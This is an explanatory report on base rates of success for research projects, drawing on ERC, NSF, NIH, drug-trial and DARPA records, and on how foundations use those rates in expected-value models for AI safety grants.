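# Base Rates of Success for Research Projects, and Their Use in Models of AI Safety Grants

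## What is a base rate, and what does it do in a grant model?

A base rate is the share of past cases of a given kind that had a given outcome. If 30 of 100 earlier software projects met their deadlines, the base rate of meeting the deadline for such projects is 30%. Foundations and government agencies can use base rates to estimate how likely a proposed research project is to succeed. These estimates matter most when the work is speculative, as it often is in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

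Suppose a small team asks a foundation for $300,000 to build a tool that would let engineers look inside an AI model and search for faults that ordinary testing misses. In its application, the team estimates a 70% chance that a leading AI company or a government institute will adopt the tool, but it does not explain where the estimate comes from. The foundation has to decide what to do with it.

### The grant model

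A grant model is a calculation of a grant's expected value from its cost, its probability of success and the value of success. In its simplest form:

expected value = probability of success × value of success − cost

The value of success is hard to measure because adopted safety tools have no market price. The foundation can estimate it by asking how much it would pay for guaranteed adoption. Suppose the answer is $750,000, and that nobody would build the tool without the grant.

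At the applicant's 70%, the gross value is 0.70 × $750,000 = $525,000. Subtracting the $300,000 cost leaves an expected value of $225,000, so the foundation should fund the project. At 35%, the gross value is $262,500 and the expected value is minus $37,500, so the foundation should decline. The break-even probability is the cost divided by the value of success, which here is $300,000 / $750,000, or 40%. The foundation only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 40%, and even a rough base rate may be enough to tell.

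In practice, funders use more elaborate versions. *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (Hickman, 2025) describes the one used at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Staff multiply the benefits per year by the years of benefit and the chance of success, then divide by the cost. Some of the funder's programs keep standard base rates for the chance of success, such as a 50% chance that a Phase 1 drug trial advances to Phase 2, and staff adjust them for each grant. A grant with a low chance of success can still be funded, because Coefficient Giving practices hits-based giving, which means backing many projects that will probably fail for the sake of a few very large successes.

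Because this version yields a ratio, the funder compares it with a minimum return, its "bar", and the break-even probability becomes the bar times the cost, divided by the value of success. A worked example in Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) shows how much can hang on the probability. The grant supported a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap and widely available drug, as an added treatment for tuberculosis. Staff valued success at 54 billion of the funder's own units, each worth as much as one dollar given to a person earning $50,000 a year. They put the total cost of further trials and rollout at $7 million and the chance of success at 40%. That gives a return of about 3,000 times the cost, against a bar of about 2,000. Halving the chance to 20% would bring the return down to about 1,540, below the bar, and break-even lies near 26%.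 More than a year later the staff thought that 30% would have been closer to the mark. On that change alone the grant still passes, with much less room. (They would also have changed other inputs, and on balance the revisions raised the return.)

The value of a grant depends on how much it raises the probability of success, since a project may have a fair chance without the money. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* adds that a donor's gift is itself evidence of success, because the donor would not have backed a project that looked doomed. A careless forecast mixes up that evidence with the effect of the money. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, a case study from a company that sells AI forecasts, covers 18 AI safety proposals that were open to donors in July 2026. One proposal similar to the invented grant is from Transluce, a research lab that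 builds tools for examining AI models. The forecast is about whether two leading AI companies or government institutes will document their use of those tools in official evaluations by the end of 2028. FutureSearch put the chance at 21% if the donor gave nothing and 31% if the donor gave the full $1.96 million, so the figure for that donor's model is 10 percentage points. For the invented grant, the probability of success with the grant equals the increase due to the grant only because, by assumption, no one else would pay.

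### Inside view and outside view

A base rate is the share of similar past projects that succeeded. For a tool that inspects AI models, it could be the share of earlier tools of this kind that a leading company or a government institute adopted. The past projects used for comparison are called the reference class. Judging a project by starting from their record is called the outside view. The inside view judges the project from its own details, such as the team's skill, the tool's design, and the people the team knows at AI companies.

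A prior is the probability of success that a foundation assigns to a project before looking at its particulars. A base rate makes a good prior, but not every prior is a base rate. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) points out that a figure is a base rate because of the kind of data behind it, and a prior because of the order in which the information arrives. A program officer's hunch from before the application came in is a prior with no record behind it. A success rate that the officer finds a week after reading the application is still a base rate.

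### Where the method comes from

The case for the outside view began with experiments on how people predict. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told one group of volunteers that 100 personality sketches described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told a second group that the numbers were reversed. Both groups read the same five sketches and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. The estimates averaged 50% in the first group and 55% in the second, but they should have been much further apart. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, a sketch that warrants a probability of 50% in the first group warrants about 84% in the second.

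One of the sketches held no clue to the man's profession, and the median answer to it was 50% in both groups. When the volunteers were told nothing about the man, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. A sketch with no useful information was enough to make them ignore the base rate. This finding is uncomfortable for anyone who reads grant applications, which consist mostly of detail.

In their 1977 report, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored, the two psychologists offered a remedy in five steps. An expert chooses a reference class, estimates how outcomes in it are distributed, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how well such intuitions usually predict, and then corrects the estimate:

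corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, from 0 for useless intuitions to 1 for perfect ones. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. He believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which implies an r of about 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. If his impressions were no better than chance, r would be 0 and he should forecast 4,000 copies for every such book. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had yet systematically evaluated the procedure.

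They also explained why even honest planners tend to be too optimistic, a pattern they called the planning fallacy. A plan works only if nothing important goes wrong, and people underrate how quickly small risks add up. If ten independent mishaps each have a 5% chance of happening, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. A forecaster who takes the outside view doesn't need to list the mishaps, because the record of past projects already includes their effects.

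*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) extended the argument to decisions in organisations, where managers treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Its best-known example is one of Kahneman's own projects, which he describes again in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write an Israeli high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the members privately estimated how much longer a finished draft would take, and their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate.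 The team carried on and finished the book eight years later. Kahneman regards the accuracy of Fox's figures in this case as a fluke, but argues that a well-chosen reference class generally shows at least roughly where the answer lies.

The first people to apply the method routinely were transport planners. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out the technique, reference class forecasting, in three steps:

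1. Identify a class of similar past projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class from reliable data.
3. Place the new project in the distribution.

The reference class for British roads contained 172 completed projects. Their record implied that planners who would accept only a 20% risk of going over budget should add 32% to their cost estimate, raising a £100 million estimate to £132 million. The UK Department for Transport adopted such additions in 2004. That October, the engineering firm Ove Arup applied them to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Arup added the 57% for rail to the base cost of £255 million and got £400 million, compared with the promoter's estimate of about £320 million, which already included allowances. Planners may use a smaller addition only if they have evidence that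 they estimate costs better than their predecessors did. Funders could reasonably ask for the same kind of evidence from a grant applicant who claims to be an exception.

Building projects are a favourable case for base rates, because there are many of them and each ends with a final cost to compare with the first estimate. Even so, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls collecting comparable projects with valid data the hardest and most time-consuming part of the work. Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a reference class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes.

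### Four levels of success

"Success" in a research grant can mean at least four things, each more demanding than the last, whereas a road's cost overrun is a number that any auditor can check.

| Level of success | Meaning | In the invented grant |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The team completes the work | The team releases a finished tool |
| Result | The work does what the team hoped | In trials, the tool finds faults that other methods miss |
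| Uptake | Others use it | A leading AI company or a government institute examines its own models with the tool |
| Final effect | The world changes as intended | An inspection exposes a dangerous fault, and the company fixes it before anyone comes to harm |

Kahneman's team finished its textbook, but by then the Ministry of Education had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used the book. Fox's 40% was the rate of failure to deliver a textbook. A ministry that wanted pupils to reason better would have been badly wrong to read it as a 60% chance of achieving that.

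The same mistake can reverse the decision on the inspection tool. The foundation's $750,000 is the value of uptake, so it must be multiplied by the probability of uptake. Suppose the foundation finds that four in five comparable teams finish their tools, and enters 80%. The model then gives an expected value of $300,000, which clearly favors making the grant. But if a leading company or institute adopts only one in three finished tools, the chance of uptake is 0.80 × 1/3, or about 27%. The gross value falls to $200,000 and the expected value to minus $100,000. The foundation could also keep the 80% and lower the value instead. A finished tool with a one-in-three chance of adoption is worth $250,000, and 80% of that is again $200,000. Either correction works because the probability and the value then refer to the same level of success.

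A careful model has a separate entry for each level of success. Coefficient Giving used this approach for a project to establish handheld scanners as a standard way of detecting lead in paint. For the result, staff estimated a 50% chance that the work would validate the scanners well enough for publication as a reference method. For uptake, they assumed that countries with 20% of the lead burden in poorer nations would then use the method. For the final effect, they assumed that this would cut lead exposure from paint in those countries by 32%. Since paint accounts for about 5% of all lead exposure there, the expected reduction in the total burden is 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.32 × 0.05, or 0.16%. Quoting the 50% as the project's "chance of success" without naming the level would leave out uptake and the final effect.

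The invented foundation stops its model at uptake, so the $750,000 it assigns to adoption includes a guess about the final effect, because adoption is worth that much only if inspections sometimes prevent harm.

### Why AI safety grants are a hard case

Kahneman and Tversky noted that next-day weather forecasters are an exception to the usual overconfidence. They attributed this to forecasters seeing similar conditions repeatedly and learning the outcome a day later. An AI safety funder has neither advantage. In *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, Muehlhauser (2016) contrasted the fairly tangible, near-term outcomes of a criminal justice campaign with the speculative, much longer-term forecasts behind grants on advanced AI. The final effect of a tool for inspecting AI models may depend on models that do not exist yet. In the meantime, many grants are neither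 successes nor failures, and the base rate depends on whether the person calculating it counts them as failures or leaves them out.

FutureSearch chose to forecast uptake because impact is hard to measure and people disagree about it, but uptake can also be hard to observe. Anthropic mentioned one of Transluce's tools in the system card for Claude 4, which reported the company's tests of that model. FutureSearch found no mention in the flagship system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI have published since, though Transluce reports widespread use. A count of public documents misses companies that use a tool without writing about it, so a rate based on such a count is probably too low.

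With so little evidence available, estimates differ. For a project on verifying how developers train their models, FutureSearch's system estimated an 11% chance of uptake without the donor's money, while a general-purpose AI agent with the same starting information estimated 28%. Funders also rarely go back to check the results. *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* notes that even GiveWell, a charity evaluator with a reputation for rigour, began retrospective evaluations of its grants only in 2025 and has completed very few.

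Small numbers would be a problem even with perfect records. If the foundation found ten earlier inspection tools, three of which had won a leading user, the base rate would be 30%, below the 40% that the grant needs. But the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 7% to about 65%. Agencies that fund ordinary research have records of many thousands of completed grants, which a foundation can also use, though those projects are less similar to the one it is considering.

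## How often do funded research projects succeed?

Research agencies keep careful records of what they spend and what their grantees publish, but few judge whether each project succeeded. The European Research Council, which the EU set up in 2007 to fund research on scientific merit alone, is an exception. In the United States, evaluators have studied a few programmes for unusually risky research. The drug industry has the most complete records, because a regulator must approve every product before it is sold. The success rates in these records range from about 5% to 80%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what evaluators counted as success and which projects they left out.

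### The European Research Council's panels

The European Research Council's *The ERC pioneering years*, published in 2024, covers grants from the 2007 to 2013 funding rounds. The council drew a random sample of about 40% of the completed projects, in proportion to the types of grant and fields of research. A typical project lasted five years and was assessed two years after it ended. Twenty-five panels of three or four senior researchers graded the projects between 2015 and 2022. Panel members could not grade projects they had helped select, and each panel had at least one member with no earlier role at the council. The panels received each project's original plan, the investigator's final report and citation statistics, and were told to rely mainly on the content of the publications.

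They gave each project one of four grades:

- scientific breakthrough: 20%
- major scientific advance: 58%
- incremental contribution: 20%
- no appreciable contribution: 2%

The council counted work as a breakthrough only if it created a new paradigm, changed an accepted one quickly and profoundly, or produced findings or tools that "have swept through a field". This is a form of uptake, because other scientists have to change how they think or work. One breakthrough was the discovery of microbes called the Asgard archaea by Thijs Ettema's group in Uppsala. The discovery largely settled a dispute about the main branches of the tree of life. Another project identified a gut bacterium that may help against obesity and diabetes. European regulators have since accepted the bacterium as a food, and a start-up grew out of the work. The grade does not cover the final effect, which in this case is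 whether fewer people fall ill.

The questionnaire had no comparable definition of "major scientific advance". This grade is closer to a result, because it means that a few people who know the field thought the work had moved it forward. More than half of the projects received it, so the combined figure of 78% for breakthroughs and major advances depends heavily on where the panels drew the line between "major" and "incremental".

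That line may have moved over time. The European Research Council's (2021) report on the 2020 round lists the grades for each year. The combined share rose from 71.4% in 2015 to 81.4% in 2020, while the share of breakthroughs fell from 21.6% to 17.9%. The 2020 round covered 225 projects, so chance alone could shift its share of breakthroughs by about five percentage points either way, which could explain the fall. The ten-point rise in the combined share is harder to attribute to chance. Either the later projects were better or the panels had become more generous, and the grades alone are not enough to tell which.

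The European Research Council awarded nearly 300 grants in 2007 and 900 in 2013, and the share of breakthroughs stayed roughly level. This could mean that a bigger budget would produce proportionately more breakthroughs, as the council infers, or that panels tend to give their top grade to the best fifth of whatever they read.

On balance, the 78% is probably too high for everything the council funded. The sample left out a few projects with unusual histories, such as those that ended unexpectedly early. The council chose the judges, most of whom had served on its panels before, and they relied partly on the investigator's own account of the project. The timing of the grading biases the figure downward, because some of the projects with low grades had collected archaeological or astronomical data, and the panels accepted that such data can take longer than two years to show their value.

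The panels also found that nearly half of the projects had already had at least a moderate effect on the economy, society, policy or industry, although the council does not select for this. They expected more than 70% to have such effects eventually. Only the first figure belongs in a base rate, because the second is a forecast.

### Did the risky projects do better?

The panels also judged whether each project had been "high-risk/high-gain" when it was funded. High risk meant that the investigator might well miss the goals despite their best efforts. The panels put 65% of projects in this class, and rated 28% as high-gain with moderate risk and 7% as low-gain. The high-risk class produced 83% of the breakthroughs. Since 20% of all projects produced a breakthrough, these figures imply a rate of about 26% for high-risk projects (0.83 × 20% / 65%) and about 10% for the others. In the 2020 round,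 88% of the high-risk projects were at least major advances, compared with 81.4% of all projects. The European Research Council concluded that funding risky research does not lower performance.

This result is odd, because if risky projects are the most likely to miss their goals, more of them should get low grades, even if a few do extremely well. One likely explanation is hindsight. The evaluators rated the risk about seven years after the funding decision, when they already knew the results. A project that changed its field looks bold in retrospect, but one that came to little may look badly planned rather than risky.

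The label also combines risk with gain, so projects with little to gain, which could hardly have produced a breakthrough, all fall into the comparison group. The threshold for risk was low, since evaluators could tick "agree" even if only some of the objectives were risky and the main one was not. The comparison therefore doesn't show that riskier proposals have better odds. Ratings from before the funding decision would be a much better test, and the council may have them, since it used the same criterion to assess proposals until 2024.

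The panels picked one or more reasons from a list for each project with one of the two lowest grades. Apart from "general underperformance", the most common reason was overambition. Investigators had underestimated how hard it would be to build an instrument or collect data, or had set too many goals for a small team. In some cases the panels thought the plan had been unrealistic from the start. This fits the planning fallacy that Kahneman and Tversky described.

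False hypotheses were a less common reason. In those projects, the team had usually found no alternative approach and reached only its secondary goals. Other projects struggled with late components, staff departures, or patient recruitment. A few investigators aimed too low and settled for partial results, leaving harder questions in their proposals unanswered. The panels recommended testing the critical hypothesis early and planning for the possibility that it is wrong, both of which a funder can check for in an application.

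### Small grants without peer review

From 1990 to 2006, the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency for basic research, ran a programme with almost the opposite design. Its Small Grants for Exploratory Research let a programme director fund a risky idea without outside review, based on a short proposal and usually after a conversation with the scientist. The NSF made 4,972 of these awards, worth $284 million in total, or about $57,000 each, although the evaluators give the average as $54,000. Grants lasted up to two years and were capped at $200,000, a limit the agency later raised to $400,000.

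Wagner and Alexander's *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (2013) describes the evaluation they led for SRI International, a non-profit research company under contract to the NSF. They expected about 10% of projects to have significant outcomes and 1% to have spectacular ones. These priors came from Thomas Kuhn's theory that science alternates between normal work and revolutions, not from data on past projects. They found that more than 10% of projects had led to transformative results.

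To reach this conclusion, the evaluators interviewed 20 programme managers, surveyed more than 4,000 grantees (80% replied), and analysed publications, citations and patents. They chose their case studies from projects that the grantee or programme director had described as likely to be transformative. They preferred awards from before 2002, which had had time to make a difference, and used citation data and other documents to check the importance of each.

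One of the cases concerns nanopores, tiny holes in a membrane that a strand of DNA can pass through. In the early 1990s, no refereed journal had published the idea of using nanopores to sequence DNA. A scientist used one of the small grants for part of a joint project on the idea. The team showed that a nanopore could detect DNA and RNA and measure the strands' length. Other scientists took up the work, and it became a foundation for a new method of rapid sequencing. The grant clearly mattered, but it paid for only part of the first step.

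The case is impressive, but there is much less evidence for the percentage. More than 10% of 4,972 awards would be about 500 transformative projects. Wagner and Alexander describe five cases in detail and list citation counts for seven papers, but they don't give a count of the rest. The citation counts include both papers that cite the original and papers that cite those papers. One paper with 38 direct citations reaches 934 this way, and it is hard to know whether that is a lot without the same count for ordinary NSF papers.

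It is also unclear which of the two expectations the finding should be compared with. The evaluators use the figure of more than 10% for "transformative" results in one passage and, in another, for "spectacular" success, which they describe as the creation of whole new fields. The programme did roughly as well as they had expected if the figure means significant outcomes, and about ten times better if it means spectacular ones. They also compare the figure with a 2007 report from the US National Academies, which put the expected share of transformative research projects at about 3%.

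Wagner and Alexander acknowledged this difficulty, writing that the share of good and bad outcomes in a high-risk programme is "beyond quantification". Others tend to leave out this caution when they quote the number. In *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF*, David reports that one in ten of the grants had transformative results, which he says the evaluators had "defined rigorously". He was also using the essay to raise money for the small-grants programme he runs at the Experiment Foundation. Funders should treat the one-in-ten figure as an informed impression, probably on the high side, because the evaluators relied on grantees and programme staff to point out the successes.

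The survey also has figures on less dramatic outcomes, which are easier to use. Some 53% of grantees said they had developed a new technique, research tool or instrument. About two-thirds had based a regular grant proposal on their results or planned to. Of these, about 17% had not yet submitted one. Of the proposals known to have been submitted, 73% had won funding, 18% had failed and 9% were still under review. Multiplying these shares suggests that at most about 40% of grantees had turned a small grant into a regular one by the time of the survey. A funder that counts a pilot project as a success if it attracts further money could use that as a base rate. The figures are self-reported, so they may be somewhat flattering, though grantees are less likely to misremember an award than to overrate a discovery.

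### Why 78% and 10% do not conflict

The 78% includes every European project that a panel thought had made at least a major advance, while the 10% includes only NSF projects that the evaluators thought had been transformative. The closest European grade to "transformative" is "breakthrough", which 20% of projects achieved. The difference to explain is therefore between 20% and something above 10%.

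The two funders also supported different kinds of work. The European grants typically lasted five years and went to investigators who had passed a demanding peer review. The American grants lasted at most two years, and many were meant only to show whether an idea deserved a full proposal. In 2005 the NSF funded 76% of applications to the programme, more than three times its rate for reviewed proposals, although programme directors had discouraged many applicants with weak ideas from writing them up. European panels graded a random sample of projects, while the American evaluators looked for successes. Given these differences, a factor of two between the success rates is not surprising, and it is weak evidence of which programme was better run.

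Confusing the levels of success would be a more serious mistake. Suppose a foundation multiplies the value it puts on a scientific breakthrough by 78%, the figure in the council's summary. The rate for breakthroughs is 20%, so the model would overstate the expected gross value almost fourfold.

### Comparing risky grants with ordinary ones

Neither evaluation included a control group. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, commissioned a study that did. *Evaluation of the Research Outputs from the 2010-2012 NIH Transformative Research Awards* (Tinkle, Han and colleagues, 2021) examined 57 grants for risky projects that might create or overturn a scientific paradigm. It compared them with 169 ordinary NIH project grants of similar length and cost.

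Senior scientists then read the three most cited papers from each grant whose holder had answered a survey. They credited the research with an immediate and significant shift in practice or thinking in 32% of their reviews of the transformative awards and 15% of their reviews of the ordinary grants. They credited it with a new technology that had significantly improved current practice in 58% of reviews of the transformative awards and 32% for the ordinary grants. The difference disappeared on less demanding questions. About 75% of the reviews in both groups reported a gradual but building shift, and more than 90% agreed that the research had furthered existing practice or thinking.

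The 15% figure shows how often reviewers see a rapid shift in work that nobody selected for its power to transform a field. Without that comparison, the NIH might have credited the whole 32% to the programme. The difference of 17 percentage points is a better guide to what the programme added, but it is very uncertain. There were 60 reviews of 22 transformative awards and 83 reviews of 29 ordinary ones. Even if every review were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3 to 31 points. The real uncertainty is greater because several reviewers often judged the same award.

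Both rates are probably too high. Only 42% of the transformative awardees and 21% of the ordinary grantees answered the survey, and scientists with successful projects may have been more likely to reply. Tinkle and colleagues also excluded grants that had produced fewer than three papers, which removed some of the least productive. The awardees themselves suggested many of the possible reviewers, and in about a quarter of the reviews, the reviewer did not feel qualified to assess the work's scientific impact. However, the study may have missed some successes, because it covered publications only up to a year after each project ended, and Tinkle and colleagues think that a transformation can take a decade or more to recognise.

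The awardees answered the same questions and judged their work more favorably than the outside reviewers did. Every holder of a transformative award who answered the question agreed that their research combined ideas or approaches in a new way that significantly changed research practice. The reviewers agreed in 69% of their reviews. For new therapies or clinical tools that significantly changed research or practice, the figures were 71% for awardees and 36% for reviews. Some of the gap may be because the reviewers saw only three papers per award. But a funder who builds a base rate from grantees' final reports should expect it to be well above what outsiders would find.

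### Clinical trials, where the test comes first

In the evaluations so far, somebody had to decide after the fact what counted as success. A clinical trial normally names its main outcome before it starts, so the result is much easier to check. *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism in sample size* compares the plans of such trials with their results. Of the 50 trials in the analysis, 25 had a statistically significant positive result. The rate was 67% for the 15 industry-sponsored trials and 43% for the 35 researcher-initiated ones, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance.

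The success rate depends heavily on which trials are counted. The researchers began with 86 eligible trials and excluded 36. They could find no report with the main outcome for 31 of these, four had recruited fewer than 40% of the planned participants, and one had an unclear target. The success rate was 50% among the remaining trials, but it would fall to 29% if all 36 excluded trials counted as failures. The true rate for all 86 is probably between the two, because disappointing trials are less likely to be published. A charitable funder who looks up earlier projects online will have the same problem, since failed projects leave fewer records.

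A new drug needs positive results from several trials. Companies first test a drug's safety in a small number of people (Phase I), then look for signs that it works (Phase II), and then try to confirm the benefit in large trials (Phase III). If these go well, the company applies to a regulator for approval. The usual estimate is that one in ten drugs that enter Phase I is approved.

*Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counted 2,092 active ingredients that 18 large companies tested between 2006 and 2022. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 274 new drugs from these companies in the same period. The average of the companies' success rates is 14.3%. Dividing total approvals by total ingredients gives a lower rate, 13.1%, because some of the companies with the most ingredients had below-average rates.

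They did not break the result down by phase, but they cite two earlier analyses that did:

| Step | 2003–2011 | 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I to Phase II | 64% | 52.0% |
| Phase II to Phase III | 32% | 28.9% |
| Phase III to application | 60% | 57.8% |
| Application to approval | 83% | 90.6% |
| Phase I to approval | 10.4% | 7.9% |

A drug company could truthfully give its chance of success as 91%, 58% or 8%, depending on which stages of development it counts. The pass rate is lowest at Phase II, when trials move from testing whether people can tolerate the drug to testing whether it helps them. Drug development takes about 14 years on average, of which the clinical phases take eight to ten. Even the 8% excludes the earlier laboratory work, where many ideas fail, so the chance for a new idea is lower still.

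The gap between 14.3% and 7.9% has several possible causes. The 7.9% figure covers 9,704 development programmes at 1,779 companies, including many small ones, while the 14.3% figure covers only large firms with long experience. Whether success is counted by drug or by programme may matter as much. If a company tests one drug against five diseases and wins approval for one, its success rate is 100% by drug but 20% by programme.

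Schuhmacher and colleagues could not correct for trials that began before their study period or ended after it. Drugs still in trials in 2022 count as tested but not as approved, which lowers the success rate. Approvals early in the period may rest on work from before 2006, which would raise it. Large companies also get about 65% of their new drugs from outside, mostly from biotech firms. If a company buys a drug that has already passed its early tests, the company's record may include the approval but not the failures of the seller's other drugs.

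Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, point out that earlier estimates relied on fairly small samples from industry-curated databases, with a risk of selection bias. They assembled 406,038 entries on trials of more than 21,000 compounds between 2000 and 2015, and several of their estimates differed from the earlier ones.

Still, the overall failure rate for drugs has been stable for a long time. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collected published failure rates back to 1963 and found that between 80% and 91% of drugs entering trials had failed, with the highest rates in the 2000s and 2010s. Several of its authors belong to organisations that oppose animal testing, and the paper uses the failures to argue for replacing it. They have a reason to stress failure, but their range is close to the estimates from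 researchers without that interest.

They also attributed about 77% of failures to biological causes, such as a drug that was unsafe or did not work. The other 23% were for commercial or strategic reasons, or for reasons the company did not disclose. Dropping a promising drug to save money counts as a failure, so the approval rate somewhat understates how often the science was sound. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives a related reason for falling rates. When many companies pursue the same kind of drug, one that works can still have little future because it is neither the first nor the best of its kind.

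Approval rates vary widely around the industry average. In Citeline's white paper of the same name, the chance of approval ranges from 4.5% for respiratory drugs to 19.1% for blood disease drugs, with cancer drugs at 4.7%. Among the 18 large companies, it ranges from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. Despite its low rate, AbbVie had a major commercial success in Humira, an anti-inflammatory drug with total sales of nearly $200 billion between 2002 and 2023. Hits-based giving similarly relies on a few large successes to make up for many failures.

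More recent data suggest that the decline has at least paused. IQVIA (2026), a company that sells data and research services to drug makers, finds that success rates across the industry are holding steady. It also reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at emerging companies succeeded in Phase I in the latest three-year period, a higher rate than for other programmes at similar companies. But Phase I is an early stage that many drugs pass. If its success rate rose from 52% to 75% and the later rates in the table stayed the same, the chance of approval would increase only from about 8% to about 11%. AI could improve the odds more if it also helped companies choose drugs that work, but that improvement would show up in Phases II and III.

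Approval is still only a result. The regulator has accepted that the drug is safe and effective enough, but doctors may not prescribe it and patients may not be able to afford it, so even the drug industry's approval records don't measure uptake or final effect.

### The rates side by side

| Record | What counted as success | Denominator | Who judged | Rate | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
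| European Research Council grants | Breakthrough (uptake by scientists) | Random sample of about 40% of completed projects | Expert panels chosen by the funder | 20% | Unclear: friendly judges, but only two years of hindsight |
| The same grants | Breakthrough or major advance (at least a result) | The same sample | The same panels | 78% | Too high: no definition of "major" |
| NSF small exploratory grants | Transformative outcome (uptake by scientists) | 4,972 awards | Evaluators, with leads from grantees and staff | Over 10% | Too high: no published tally |
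| The same grants | New technique, tool or instrument (result) | Grantees who answered the survey | The grantees | 53% | Too high: self-reports |
| NIH transformative awards | Immediate and significant shift (uptake by scientists) | 60 reviews of 22 awards | Senior scientists | 32% | Too high: low response, least productive grants missing |
| Ordinary NIH grants | The same | 83 reviews of 29 grants | Senior scientists | 15% | Too high, for the same reasons |
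| Clinical trials | Significant positive result (result) | 50 trials with usable results | Statistical test | 50% | Too high: 36 trials missing |
| Drugs at 18 large companies | First approval (result) | 2,092 active ingredients | FDA | 14.3% average, 13.1% pooled | Unclear: errors in both directions |
| Drugs at 1,779 companies | Approval (result) | 9,704 development programmes | Regulator | 7.9% | Too low as a measure of the science: some failures are commercial |

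## How often do DARPA programs reach their goals?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for early work on the internet and stealth aircraft, and the US government has since set up similar agencies for intelligence and energy. DARPA is an obvious source of a base rate for speculative technology projects, but data on its results are limited. Government auditors tried to find its success rate in 2015 and concluded that the agency's data were inadequate for calculating one. The most useful figure is that the military adopted something from two-thirds of a group of 18 programs that began around 1991.

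### How a program works

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), about 100 program managers oversee roughly $3 billion a year, which goes mainly to companies, universities and other laboratories. The managers usually stay for three to five years. They create new programs themselves and can stop projects that are not working, provided their superiors agree, whereas their counterparts at the National Science Foundation mostly inherit existing programs and choose projects by peer review.

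A manager asks the armed services what they need and researchers what might be possible, and then sets a technical goal that contractors could reach within a fixed time and budget. To win approval, the manager should be able to answer a set of questions that George Heilmeier wrote when he was the agency's director in the 1970s. *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, by Cheney and Van Atta, lists these questions, which include who would care if the work succeeded and what tests at the midpoint and the end would show whether it had. A program typically lasts three to five years. DARPA then hopes for a transition, in which a military service or a company takes over the technology and pays to develop it further.

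A program can fail to reach its technical goal, which is a result, or fail to transition, which is a form of uptake. In 2011, a hypersonic test vehicle lost much of its outer shell and exploded nine minutes into a planned 30-minute flight. The program missed its technical goal and ended that year. A 1990s program on using diamond to manage heat was a technical success, but the military did not adopt the product, so the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001) does not count it as a transition.

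Stealth aircraft could easily have gone the same way. By 1975, two companies had credible designs for a plane that radar could barely detect, but the Air Force saw little value in one. Heilmeier refused to build a prototype without its support. The Air Force agreed only after the Pentagon's research chief promised not to take the money from its existing programs, such as the F-16 fighter. The prototype flew in 1977, and the Air Force received its first stealth fighter in 1981.

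Stealth is one of nine cases that Cheney and Van Atta examine, and they warn readers not to generalise from these cases. They chose cases they could easily get information about, often because they knew the people involved, rather than drawing a random sample. DARPA publicises its successes more than its failures, its managers talk more freely about programs that are already public, and journalists then write about those programs. Several of the people they interviewed also described their own program as atypical. Famous programs show that very large successes are possible, but not how many other programs DARPA had to fund to get them.

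### Why the auditors could not give a rate

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers 150 programs that DARPA had "successfully completed" in fiscal years 2010 to 2014. GAO concluded that some of the technologies had reached military users, but declined to give a transition rate because DARPA had defined and assessed its outcomes inconsistently.

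Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), a news report on the review, describes one of the disagreements. DARPA had recorded a program as having gone on to further development, but GAO classified it as a failure to transition because its funding had ended. Both could be accurate, since a technology can move to a new sponsor and then lose its funding, so the transition rate depends on how long after the handover someone checks.

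Even with consistent records, the 150 programs would only give a success rate for completed programs, because they exclude any that DARPA stopped early or did not complete successfully. Suppose DARPA had started 200 programs to get those 150, and 75 of the 150 had transitioned. The rate would be 50% of completed programs but only 37.5% of programs started. A funder deciding on a new grant needs the lower figure, because it does not yet know whether the project will be completed.

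GAO also studied a random sample of 10 programs in detail and identified four factors that had contributed to transition:

- military or commercial demand for the technology
- a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest
- active collaboration with the organisations that might adopt the technology
- clearly defined technical goals that the program then achieved

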